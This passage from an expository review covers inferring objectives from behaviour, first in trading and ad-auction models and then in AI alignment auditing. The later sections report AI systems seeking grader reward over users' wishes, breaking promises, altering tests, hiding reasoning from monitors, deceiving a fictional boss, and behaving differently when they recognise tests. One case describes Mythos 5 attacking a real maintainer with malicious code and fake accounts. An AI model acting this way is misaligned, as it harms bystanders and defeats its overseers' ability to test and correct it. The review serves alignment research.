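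The two versions of the learner had the same reward but behaved differently. The version that distinguished five levels sold heavily at first, while it had many shares left, and then slowed down. The version that distinguished ten levels did not follow this pattern. It sold more when the spread was wide and few buyers were waiting, which is usually a bad time to sell. Yet the two versions earned similar amounts. An observer who assumed that both were optimal might conclude that the ten-level version had an incentive to sell quickly, when it actually had the same reward and had learned less about how to earn it. It was still encountering new situations when training ended after 1,000 simulated days.

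Dicks and Gebbie suggest that the other traders' reactions may have made many ways of selling almost equally profitable. If so, the reward does little to steer the learner towards any one of them. The learner's behaviour then depends heavily on what it can perceive and on chance events in training, and reveals less about the reward.

### Inferring rewards from an order book

Researchers can test IRL on simulated traders whose rewards are known. An early example is Roa-Vicens, Chtourou and colleagues (2019), *Towards Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Limit Order Book Dynamics*. In each period of its simulation, three scripted traders each place one order at either the best bid or the best ask. An expert trader decides how many orders to try to fill on each side, and may own or owe at most five units of stock.

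One version of the expert simply gets a reward of 1 for each order it fills. The other version's reward is

1 − exp[−α (orders filled − β × |stock|)],

where β is its dislike of holding stock and α is its aversion to risk. Three IRL methods tried to infer the reward from between 512 and 16,384 demonstrations. All three did fairly well with the simple reward. With the second, the two that allowed for curved reward functions did much better than the one that assumed a straight line.

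Roa-Vicens and colleagues judged each inferred reward by finding its best policy and calculating how much less of the true reward that policy would earn than the expert's best policy. They did not compare the inferred and true rewards directly because several reward functions could have produced the expert's behaviour. But a reward that differs from the true one only by potential shaping would get a perfect score, so the test shows that the inferred rewards were good enough for trading in this market but does not show that they were the expert's own.

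The parameter α is one thing the score can miss. Write x for the number of orders filled minus β × |stock|, and suppose the expert can have x = 1 for certain or an even chance of x = 3 or x = 0. With α = 0.1, the gamble is worth 0.13 and the certain option 0.10, so the expert gambles. With α = 1, they are worth 0.48 and 0.63, so it takes the certain option. When the expert makes a single choice between certain outcomes, it picks the one with the highest x whatever α is, so an observer can't infer its aversion to risk from such choices.

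Some of the same researchers then used real market data. In *Adversarial recovery of agent rewards from latent spaces* (2019), Roa-Vicens, Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the order book of Tencent shares in Hong Kong, then trained three experts to trade in the simulated market, each with a different learning algorithm. They inferred a reward from each expert's behaviour, trained a new trader on that reward and tested the new trader on data from a later month.

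| Expert | Expert's return | Return from the inferred reward | Share of expert's return | Return from imitating the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 5,047 | 2,433 | 48% | 1,563 |
| Middle | 4,177 | 2,151 | 51% | 1,575 |
| Weakest | 1,483 | 1,268 | 85% | 1,029 |

The inferred rewards worked better than direct imitation in all three cases, so they captured something that remained useful when the market changed. However, we can't tell from the returns whether the shortfall came from an inaccurate reward or from a new trader that learned poorly from an accurate one. The 85% looks impressive only because the expert was weak. The strongest expert earned more than three times as much as the weakest, so at least one of them was far from optimal. A method that assumes experts are nearly optimal may infer false preferences from that expert's errors.

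### Traders built from language models

Experimenters can also build traders from language models and measure their biases directly. In *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, Yee and Koh (2026) measured eight biases in four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. To measure loss aversion, they offered the models gambles with an equal chance of winning some amount or losing $100. If value is proportional to money, an agent that accepts only when it could win at least $225 weights losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, which is roughly the figure for people.

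The models' loss aversion was between 1.12 and 1.90 when the prompt described an analytical investor who decides by expected values, and rose to 3.00 when it described an investor who finds losses particularly painful. Yee and Koh also simulated a market with traders who expected trends to continue. Returns in that market tended to persist for a while and later reverse, as they do in real markets, whereas rational traders produced no such persistence.

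In a controlled experiment, researchers don't have to infer traders' actions from prices, but they still have to make assumptions about how traders decide. For example, if value rises with the square root of the amount, the agent that requires $225 has a loss aversion of only 1.5. The prompts affected more than one bias, too. The one about painful losses also strengthened anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an arbitrary starting number.

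The market simulation shows that a bias can produce a pattern in prices, but not that an observer could infer the bias from the pattern. Yee and Koh note that mixtures of scripted traders, some following trends and others betting on underlying value, can generate similar patterns.

### What low regret reveals about a bidder

Online advertising provides data on real traders who learn. Advertisers bid for places beside search results, pay when someone clicks, and adjust their bids as they see how their ads perform. Economists usually infer what a click is worth to an advertiser by assuming that each advertiser is already bidding optimally given the others' bids. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that the advertiser's regret is low. Regret is how much more the advertiser would have earned, on average, by using the best single bid throughout.

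Let v be the value of a click and ε the regret. For every fixed bid the advertiser could have used instead,

v × (extra clicks) ≤ (extra cost) + ε.

A pair (v, ε) could explain the advertiser's bids if no alternative bid would have gained the advertiser more than ε.

Suppose an advertiser varied its bid and got an average of 100 clicks a day for $100. A fixed lower bid would have brought 80 clicks a day for $70, and a fixed higher bid 120 clicks for $120. The lower bid would have lost 20 clicks and saved $30, so v must be at least 1.5 − ε/20. The higher bid would have gained 20 clicks and cost $20 more, so v can be at most 1 + ε/20. If no other bid would have done better than these two, the possibilities are as follows.

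| Daily regret | Possible values of a click |
|---|---|
| Less than $5 | None |
| $5 | $1.25 |
| $7 | $1.15 to $1.35 |
| $10 | $1.00 to $1.50 |

The advertiser could value a click at $1.25 and bid fairly well, or value it at $1.50 and bid worse. Incentive and rationality trade off here as d and β do in repeated choices between two options. But here, one of the possible explanations makes the advertiser as rational as the bids allow. Choosing it gives a single estimate, but requires assuming that the advertiser made no more mistakes than needed to explain the bids.

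More auctions determine the edges of the set more precisely but don't reduce it to a point. Nekipelov and colleagues prove that, under their weaker smoothness conditions, a thousand times as many auctions cut the error in the set to roughly a tenth. The error shrinks nearly as fast as it does with a method that assumes equilibrium. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets*, a 2017 follow-up, notes that the set's shape generally depends on the settings of the advertiser's learning algorithm, so the shape might reveal something about how the advertiser learns as well as what it wants. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) still treats value and regret as unknowns to identify together.

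When Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to auctions run by Microsoft, they found that advertisers typically bid well below their estimated values, often by as much as 40%. They could not check the estimates because nobody knew the true values. Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, ran an experiment in which they knew the true values. They told or showed 120 people what a click was worth, from 21 to 45 coins, and had them bid against one another in groups of five for 25 minutes. They then estimated each person's value as the value that gave the lowest regret.

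The typical error was 23% under a payment rule that makes it best to bid one's true value, and 26% under the rule that search engines commonly use. Methods that assume equilibrium had errors of 23% under the first rule and 29% to 31% under the second, so the weaker assumption did not reduce accuracy. But the task was hard for every method. Guessing the average value, 33, for everyone would have given an error of 31%, and the best single guess, about 28.5, would have given 27%.

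The errors were also systematic. People with the highest value earned within 6% of what the best fixed bid would have brought them, while those with the lowest value earned less than half. The latter kept overbidding, perhaps because bidding sensibly meant accepting the worst places, so the method overestimated how much they valued clicks, by 37% on average under the search engines' rule. Observing them for longer would not have corrected this error.

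Nisan and Noti reduced the error considerably by adjusting for this bias, but they needed the true values to calculate the adjustment, much as other researchers needed known rewards to learn a planner. They also improved the estimates without the true values by averaging all values from 1 to 60, giving more weight to those that implied less regret. Some of this improvement may be due to the range they chose, because averaging pulls every estimate towards the middle of the range, which was close to the best single guess.

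### Scripted markets, IRL and learning markets compared

The table sets out how the ambiguity differs between these settings.

| Setting | What the observer sees | What remains unknown | What would remove the ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted market | A few statistics of prices | How many traders there are and how often they act | Records of orders and cancellations |
| IRL with a known noisy planner | One agent's states and actions | The reward, up to changes such as potential shaping | A known payoff in each state, or suitable changes in the environment |
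| IRL with an unknown planner | What the agent would do in every situation | The reward and the planner | Assumptions about goals or rationality, or similar agents with known rewards |
| Simulated market of learners | Market shares and transaction sizes | The traders' incentives and their access to customers | Each trader's own actions, a separate measure of access, and proof that the traders have finished learning |
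| Real bidders who learn | Bids and auction results | The value of a click and the bidder's regret | A separate measure of regret, or similar bidders with known values |

When simulated traders learn, the weak identification seen in scripted markets can occur together with the exact equivalence found in inverse reinforcement learning. Adding targets for the simulation to match would narrow the range of traders that fit, but even a complete record of a trader's orders would not show whether an odd decision came from an unusual goal or from poor learning.

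The modeller can answer that question in a simulation by reading the reward in the program and training the trader further to see whether its behaviour changes. Neither is possible with a real advertiser. Anyone who calibrates a market of simulated learners to real data therefore has to assume that real traders learn in much the same way. If the real traders are less skilled than the simulated ones, the modeller may attribute their mistakes to their incentives, as happened with the people who overbid for clicks.

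## What the actions of a trained AI system show about its objectives

The developers of an AI system know its training reward and learning algorithm, as does someone who simulates traders that learn. But they cannot infer from these what the system pursues, because training adjusts the system until its behaviour scores well, and a system can score well for more than one reason.

### Objectives that score equally in training

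In the best-known example, from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The agent learned to run to the right instead of learning to collect the coin, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues recount in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). In the training levels the coin was always at the right-hand end, so both objectives produced the same actions and earned the same reward. When Langosco's team put the coin somewhere else, the agent tended to run past it to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for an objective its developers did not intend.

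Training left the same kind of ambiguity that an observer faces when inferring a reward from behaviour, because nothing in the training levels favoured an agent that pursues coins over one that runs right. Moving the coin in a few training levels helps, but perhaps only slightly. Suppose the coin is worth 10 points and is out of its usual place in one training level in 100. An agent that always runs right and misses the moved coin loses an average of 0.1 points per level, which is a weak signal for the training algorithm to correct.

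With enough misplaced coins, training would favour the intended objective. Højmark and colleagues argue that this remedy may fail for reward-seeking, an objective that concerns them more in current language models. Developers train these models with a grader, an automated process that scores their output, for example by running tests on the code they write. A *reward-seeking* model does what it believes the grader rewards. If the grader scores every task as the developers intend, a reward-seeking model and a model that simply does what the developers want can both earn full marks, so adding more tasks will not make training favour one over the other. If the grader makes mistakes, the reward-seeking model can exploit them and score higher.

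Some models openly show signs of reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues tested two versions of o3, an older OpenAI model, on tasks designed to reveal it. The models mentioned the grader in their written reasoning in 30% to 32% of runs, and took a final action aimed at satisfying the grader in 39% to 42%. In one run, the user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model decided to satisfy the grader. Because the models acted to satisfy the grader more often than they mentioned it, they must sometimes have done so without mentioning it.

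### Inferring a reward from a language model's text

Researchers have also applied IRL to language models. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. They then tried to recover the training reward from the models' output. For each prompt, they paired a non-toxic text from the trained model, o⁺, with a toxic one from the original model, o⁻. They assumed that the reward had the form

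R(o) = w · h(o) + b,

where h(o) is the list of numbers with which the original model represents the text o, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. They chose the weights to make R(o⁺) exceed R(o⁻) by as much as possible, and penalised a pair in the wrong order twice as heavily.

The inferred rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic text with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 85%. On toxicity tests, new models trained on the inferred rewards matched or outperformed models trained on the original reward.

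Joselowitz and colleagues list non-identifiability among the weaknesses their work revealed. Part of it is the familiar ambiguity about level and scale, which doesn't matter for ranking texts. The pairs contain no information about the constant b, and the method fixes the scale by limiting the size of w.

A larger problem is that the accuracy figures measure agreement with toxicity labels, not with the training reward. Both inferred rewards matched the labels slightly better than the training reward did, so neither can be identical to it. Joselowitz and colleagues also sorted the texts into toxic and non-toxic before inferring any reward, so they had already specified which difference the method should look for. If training had also taught the model to flatter its users, these pairs might not have revealed it. An auditor who didn't know a system's objectives would not know which texts to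 pair.

Some of the same researchers later replaced the single estimate with a distribution over possible rewards. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) report that this distribution narrows as they add rounds of evidence, and that its remaining width helps identify prompts where the inferred reward is unreliable. Training a model on the refined reward reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true one. As in market calibration, though, evidence cannot change the odds between two rewards that predict the same text, so the distribution may be narrow partly because of the prior and the assumed planner.

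IRL also has to allow for the model's mistakes. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied a language model that had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. They assumed a softmax planner with a precision of 1 and inferred how much the model valued each position. In new cases, the inferred values predicted 45% of the actions it chose after reasoning about its move, but only 29% of those it chose before reasoning. Guessing among the four directions would have scored 25%. The task was the same both times, so a change of objective probably doesn't explain the difference. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into the wall, which an observer who assumed optimal planning would have to interpret as a preference for hitting walls.

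### Teaching a model conflicting beliefs

Suppose a shop assistant writes short emails, which his manager and his customers both like. To find out whom he is trying to please, someone could tell him that the manager prefers long emails and the customers prefer short ones. Telling him only about the manager would not be enough, because if he then wrote longer emails, he might be trying to please the manager, or he might be trying to please the customers after concluding that they like long emails too.

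Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI apply this idea to language models. Stating the preferences in a prompt was not enough, because a model may not believe them or may recognise the test. In one run, a model that read conflicting preferences sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that choice.

They changed the models' beliefs through further training instead. For each party's supposed preference, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. One copy of a model learned from documents in which graders reward double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and another learned the reverse. The documents described what each party likes but never how an AI system behaves, so that the model would have no behaviour to imitate.

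Both copies then wrote code. Let p₁ be the share of programs with double quotation marks when the grader supposedly prefers them and users don't, and let p₂ be the share when the preferences are reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference in log-odds:

Δ = ln [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln [p₂ / (1 − p₂)].

A positive Δ means the model follows the grader more than the users, and a negative Δ means the opposite. Højmark and colleagues repeated the test with two other style choices, so that no option was better on its merits. They also compared the grader with OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, with fictional European laws about code.

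To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it was right about the grader and leadership versions, but found that the user version leaned slightly towards the grader. They explain that the original model already favoured the grader and that the user version had learned its new objective less thoroughly. This is plausible, but they could look for an explanation only because they knew the right answer, and with an unfamiliar model they would not know that the result was wrong.

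They then tested four versions of o3, saved at different points during a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly against each of the other parties. Results for conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. A model that had only become more responsive to documents would have shown larger gaps in those conflicts too. The trend was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

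In one task about honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish its work without the tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
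|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version kept 91% of its promises when it believed that the grader rewards honesty, but it broke most of them when its beliefs about the grader were different. A developer who tested it only under the first condition might conclude that it was averse to breaking promises. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, produced the same pattern.

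The method also identified two models that had learned to cheat. Another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained them on coding tasks until they began to alter the tests that scored them. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The documents never mentioned this kind of cheating, so the models seem to have learned something more general than a trick for passing tests.

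### What the contrast assumes

In the earlier example of a system choosing between two treatments, the observer knew the system's goal but not its beliefs. Højmark and colleagues instead set a model's beliefs to infer its goal. They therefore have to assume that the documents changed the intended beliefs and nothing else that would affect the comparison. They did not compare the original and retrained models on a wide range of unrelated tasks.

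The documents appear to have other effects. Both sets made the early version break promises much less often than it originally did, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. An effect that both sets share need not distort the comparison, but a bias towards one party would. For example, if the documents about graders were more convincing than those about leaders, a model with no preference between the two would seem to favour the grader. Such a bias can't easily explain why the gap grew during o3's training. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether later versions had just absorbed the documents better, and found that this did not account for the increase.

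A gap of zero is harder to interpret. The model may not be reward-seeking, it may have failed to recall the documents during a difficult task, or its concept of a grader may differ from the one in the documents.

Even a large gap doesn't fully identify a model's motive. One model might pursue the grader's approval for its own sake, while another might seek approval so that developers won't modify it and it can pursue something else later. Both would follow the grader during the test, but they might behave very differently once no grader had any power over them. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both.

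### Replaying an attack

Beliefs and goals were also hard to separate in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In July 2026, the institute asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. Its written reasoning described the maintainer as a simulated character. If this was an honest mistake, the attack reveals little about how much weight the model gives to avoiding harm to people.

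In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident to find out. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue with a simulated internet. In separate runs, they stopped the model and asked it whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise permitted it.

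After about four additions, the model's output described the attack as harmful and out of bounds more than half the time. Yet with all 16 additions, the model still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it continued the attack in only three of 25 runs.

The model continued to attack when it had plenty of evidence, so a lack of evidence alone is unlikely to explain the attacks. It could probably understand the evidence, since it usually drew the right conclusion when asked. The effect of the prohibition shows that the model could change course, and that an explicit instruction influenced it far more than information about harm did.

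At least three explanations remain. The model may have recognised the harm and given it little weight compared with finishing the task. It may have persuaded itself that the maintainer was simulated because that conclusion allowed it to continue. Or it may never have considered the question while it was working. Across the models tested, 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm.

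Järviniemi and colleagues favour the explanation that Mythos 5 persuaded itself, which they call motivated reasoning. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than any other model they compared, including less capable ones from Anthropic. In 90% of its answers, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file. All the clearly bad arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. But the maintainer was real, so there was less need for bad arguments to support the opposite conclusion, and the one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it first appears. The researchers think the underlying motive was probably to complete the task, but acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect.

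The model may not have known the attack was harmful when it acted. Its answer to a question reflects its state after reading the question, which may differ from its state before. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which someone asks a language model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only that it has done so. If the model's output contains no randomness up to that point, its internal state is identical every time the game is played. If randomness is then switched on for the final answer, the model may name 7 in one game and 3 in another, and no earlier choice can account for the difference.

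Likewise, Mythos 5's answers show what it concluded when asked about harm, but not whether it had concluded this during the attack. The results also depended on the wording of the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where they said it would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch between words and actions in three models.

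### When the system recognises a test

A test can exaggerate the danger a model poses if the model detects that it is in a simulation and does things it would not do in reality. The test can also hide danger, because a model may behave better than usual if it detects that someone is testing its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues encountered both problems when they gave eight models 100 invented cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment.

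Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, both later Anthropic models. The later models also mentioned that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore could not determine whether the later models had better objectives or were better at recognising tests.

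OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have acted differently on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to take such behaviour seriously, because Mythos 5 had called its target simulated while attacking a real person.

A good test result can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten, always behaves well in those, and attacks in 5% of the tests it doesn't recognise. In 300 runs, it would fail to recognise about 30 tests and would have a 21% chance of getting through those without attacking. If it recognised none of the tests, its chance of a clean record would be less than one in a million.

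More runs would eventually expose this model. But if a model recognised every test, its record would be identical to that of a model that always behaves well, and testers could never distinguish the two by running more tests of the same kind. Testers also can't easily measure how often a model recognises a test. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of alignment, but it had raised that possibility unprompted in 2% of runs. It may have recognised many tests without saying so, or the question may have prompted it to work out the purpose.

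### Goals that come from the prompt

Language models may also lack the stable beliefs and goals that observers usually assume people have. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that a model's beliefs and goals are hard to establish and may even be underdetermined. They compare some deceptive behaviour by models to a dog whining at the door as if it needed the toilet, then playing in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened.

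In one case, a model learned to assess loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically. It may have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some applicants. An experimenter could try to tell these explanations apart by convincing the model that the monitor was off. The model might then begin to mention nationality if it had been hiding its reasons, whereas a habit would probably persist.

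Smith and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind, but warn that a prompt can change what a model believes as well as what it says. A model that contradicts its earlier answer might be lying, playing a character, or honestly reporting a belief that the new prompt produced. This complicates the strategy of watching an agent in several environments, which works only if the agent's reward stays the same. To put a language model in a new environment, an experimenter usually has to give it a new prompt, which may give it a new goal.

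Shkolnikov applies this objection to an experiment in which GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, played an investment manager. It received an inside tip, traded on it and hid the reason from its fictional boss. Nobody had told it to lie, but the prompt had supplied the role, the pressure to perform and the opportunity. How often it made the trade depended substantially on the instructions. Shkolnikov concludes that the model was acting out a deceptive character, and that the experiment does not show it had a deceptive objective of its own.

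The source of a model's objective doesn't matter to the person it deceives, and Shkolnikov accepts that such behaviour can be harmful, but the source does matter to a developer who wants to prevent it. A goal that appears only under certain instructions may disappear when the instructions change, whereas one that persists across many prompts probably requires further training to remove. The attack by Mythos 5 falls somewhere between these cases, because the institute's instructions gave the model the goal of retrieving the data but did not tell it to attack a stranger to get it.

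## Whether training records and internal evidence settle what behaviour leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees everything an agent does but nothing inside it. The developers of an AI system have its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and can record its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). They usually also have the training data and copies of the system from different stages of training. The theorems about behaviour don't establish whether this extra evidence can separate a system's goals from its reasoning, and researchers disagree about how far it can.

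### The case for looking inside

Shkolnikov imagines a program that flips two coins. The first decides whether the program trades on inside information, and the second decides whether it admits what it did. A quarter of the time it trades and hides the trade, so someone who saw only the results might suspect it of deceit. Anyone who could read the program would see that the second flip doesn't depend on the first, so nothing in the program selects the lie for its effect on anyone.

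A language model scores each possible next word and usually picks one at random, with higher-scoring words more likely, so it can strongly favour the truth and still occasionally output something false. A developer can read the scores to tell whether the model favoured the falsehood. Shkolnikov also suggests comparing two lies. Denying a trade that took place protects the model's gains, while falsely confessing to a trade gains it nothing. If the scores favour only the useful lie, the advantage of misleading someone probably influenced the scores.

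Knowing how a system works can also rule out motives that its behaviour suggests. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, mentions a well-known AI-controlled boat that went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing its race. It earned a high reward in a way its designers hadn't intended, but it wasn't reasoning about how to satisfy a grader, because it had no concept of one. Conversely, a coding model might notice that it could cheat on its tests, conclude that a grader would catch it, and solve the problem properly. It would do what the developers wanted, and only its reasoning would reveal that it was seeking reward.

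The same kind of evidence counts against some of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations. Suppose a developer finds that a network estimates the result of each option, and that changing an estimate changes the network's choice. A planner that ignores rewards would then be a poor description of how the network works, even though it predicts the same behaviour.

The sign-reversed explanation is harder to rule out. If the network calculates a number for each option and picks the option with the highest number, a developer will naturally call that number a value, but someone else could call it a measure of how bad the option is and say that the network always picks the worst. The weights and activations are the same under both descriptions. To reject the second, the developer has to assume that training produces systems that are reasonably good at getting what they pursue. This is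 a normative assumption, though few people would dispute it, and harder cases need more contentious ones. Armstrong's machine with two buttons had a completely known program, but knowing the program wasn't enough to determine which button the machine liked.

### Finding a planted objective

Anthropic tested in 2025 whether this kind of access helps in practice. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues gave a model an objective and asked four teams, who knew nothing about the objective, to investigate the model. To instil the objective, the researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, a type of grader, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases and to conceal its objective. The model also exploited biases that this later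 training had not covered, so it seemed to have learned to seek high scores from reward models in general.

Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, tried to draw the objective out in conversation, and used sparse autoencoders, which convert a network's activations into a longer list of features that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and it did not find the objective.

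Four teams are a small sample, and the planted objective was unusually easy to find in one respect, because the training data included documents that described the biases the model exploited. Training data contains no such description of an objective that arises by accident. For instance, searching the CoinRun training levels would not have shown whether the agent had learned to pursue coins or just to run right.

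Smith and colleagues doubt that trying to train an objective into a model guarantees that the model has one. A model trained to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears might be carrying out a plan, or it might be reacting by reflex, as an opossum plays dead when threatened. An auditor who discovers the phrase has not necessarily found a goal. Marks and colleagues' model is a better test case because it exploited biases that nobody had trained it to exploit, which separate reflexes would not explain.

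More recent work automates auditing. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Haiku 4.5, a small and now older Anthropic model, to question other models whose instructions contained a hidden behaviour. They began with two simple rewards, one for how concerning the findings were and one for targets with a planted behaviour. Both failed because the auditors learned to make up alarming findings or state conclusions they hadn't established. Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare pairs of investigations of the same target, and devoted half the training to avoiding false alarms.

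| Measure | Trained Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6, a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Audit quality | 72.7 | 68.0 |
| Realism of the investigation | 14.0 (4.6 before training) | 13.1 |

The trained auditor also scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. It usually varied the wording and the situation systematically, whereas the auditors with faulty rewards tended to manipulate the target or press it to confess. Systematic variation is a way of observing an agent in several environments, and it uses no internal evidence.

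A behaviour specified in a model's instructions is probably easier to draw out than one trained into its weights. The trained auditor also did well on some models from AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark of models given planted behaviours through further training. But Rosu and Wang report that, on the same benchmark, the auditing systems developers use largely failed against models hardened to resist them. The low realism scores are also a concern, because a model that recognises an audit may behave well until it ends.

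### Asking the model

When a developer asks a model what it is trying to do, the answer is more behaviour, and it can change with the role the model is playing. Marks and colleagues trained a model to conceal its objective, but it revealed information about that objective when they had it write the user's side of the conversation. They could recognise this information as true because they had planted the objective. With an unfamiliar model, they would have had two conflicting reports and no independent way to choose between them.

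Shkolnikov discusses an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which a model had to keep a secret concept in mind during a guessing game. The experimenters copied the conversation at different points and asked each copy what the secret was. The answers drifted, and Luo and colleagues concluded that the model's belief had changed. But as in the game with the secret number, the answers may show only what the model favoured once asked. A model's explanation of its own choice has the same weakness, since the model may construct a plausible reason afterwards. Evidence of what the model represented beforehand would have to come from its activations before the question.

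### Reading an agent's beliefs

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to get this kind of evidence. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, to walk to a goal square on a grid with walls, one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and the model could see the whole grid as text. Averaged over the grid sizes, 87% of its moves were on a shortest route. The other 13% could mean that the model wasn't consistently pursuing the goal, or that it was but had a mistaken idea of where things were.

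To find out, Arghal and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate neural network that takes the model's activations and predicts what is in each square. The probe was right for about 70% of squares. It tended to mark several neighbouring squares as the goal, but its best guess was on average less than two steps from the goal's true position, even on the largest grids. The researchers then worked out the best moves on this decoded map and compared the model's mistakes with them.

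On average, 57.9% of the mistaken moves were correct on the decoded map. Given the model's apparent beliefs, more than half of its mistakes therefore seem to be sensible moves based on a wrong map rather than failures to pursue the goal. The figure was 88.4% on grids with few walls and 37.4% in full mazes, where a third of all moves were mistakes.

Some of these matches are probably luck. If the goal is above and to the right on an open grid, two of the four possible moves are correct, so a random move has an even chance of fitting whatever map the probe produces. The model's moves also fitted the true grid slightly more often than the decoded map (87% against 82.5%). One would expect the opposite if the model believed the decoded map and acted on it. Arghal and colleagues think this happened because they forced the probe to name one square each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed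 several candidates for each, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did. But extra candidates also make more moves count as correct, so this improvement is hard to interpret.

Timing is another complication, because Arghal and colleagues decoded the map before the model began its written reasoning, and the model moved afterwards. A probe could recover 75% of the squares before the reasoning but only 60% after it. A second kind of probe, which predicted the model's next move, improved from 42% accuracy before the reasoning to 66% after it. The model may have turned its rough map into a decision and stopped representing the map clearly, or it may have corrected the map while reasoning, in which case the decoded beliefs are not the ones it acted on.

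The method also needed a known goal. Arghal and colleagues had told the model where to go, and used that to judge whether its beliefs explained its moves, much as an economist can assume that a tennis player wants to win. The goal was less clear in some of their experiments, where they placed a useless key on the grid. The model picked it up in 17% of runs. When two routes were equally short and one passed a key, it collected the key 67% of the time. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. It might have had a weak desire for keys or a habit of moving towards them, and a map of the squares can't distinguish the two.

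A probe for goals might settle what behaviour leaves open, but someone would have to train it on activations from models whose goals are known. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack such examples for deception, because labelling a case as deceptive requires first judging what the model believes and wants. Labels for the grids were easy to obtain because anyone can check whether a square contains a wall.

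### Changing the internal state

A probe may pick up information that is present in a network but does not affect its decisions. Researchers usually test for this by changing the internal state and checking whether the behaviour changes with it. This has worked for beliefs in at least one simple case. Arghal and colleagues cite research by Li and colleagues, who studied a model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board that influences its predictions.

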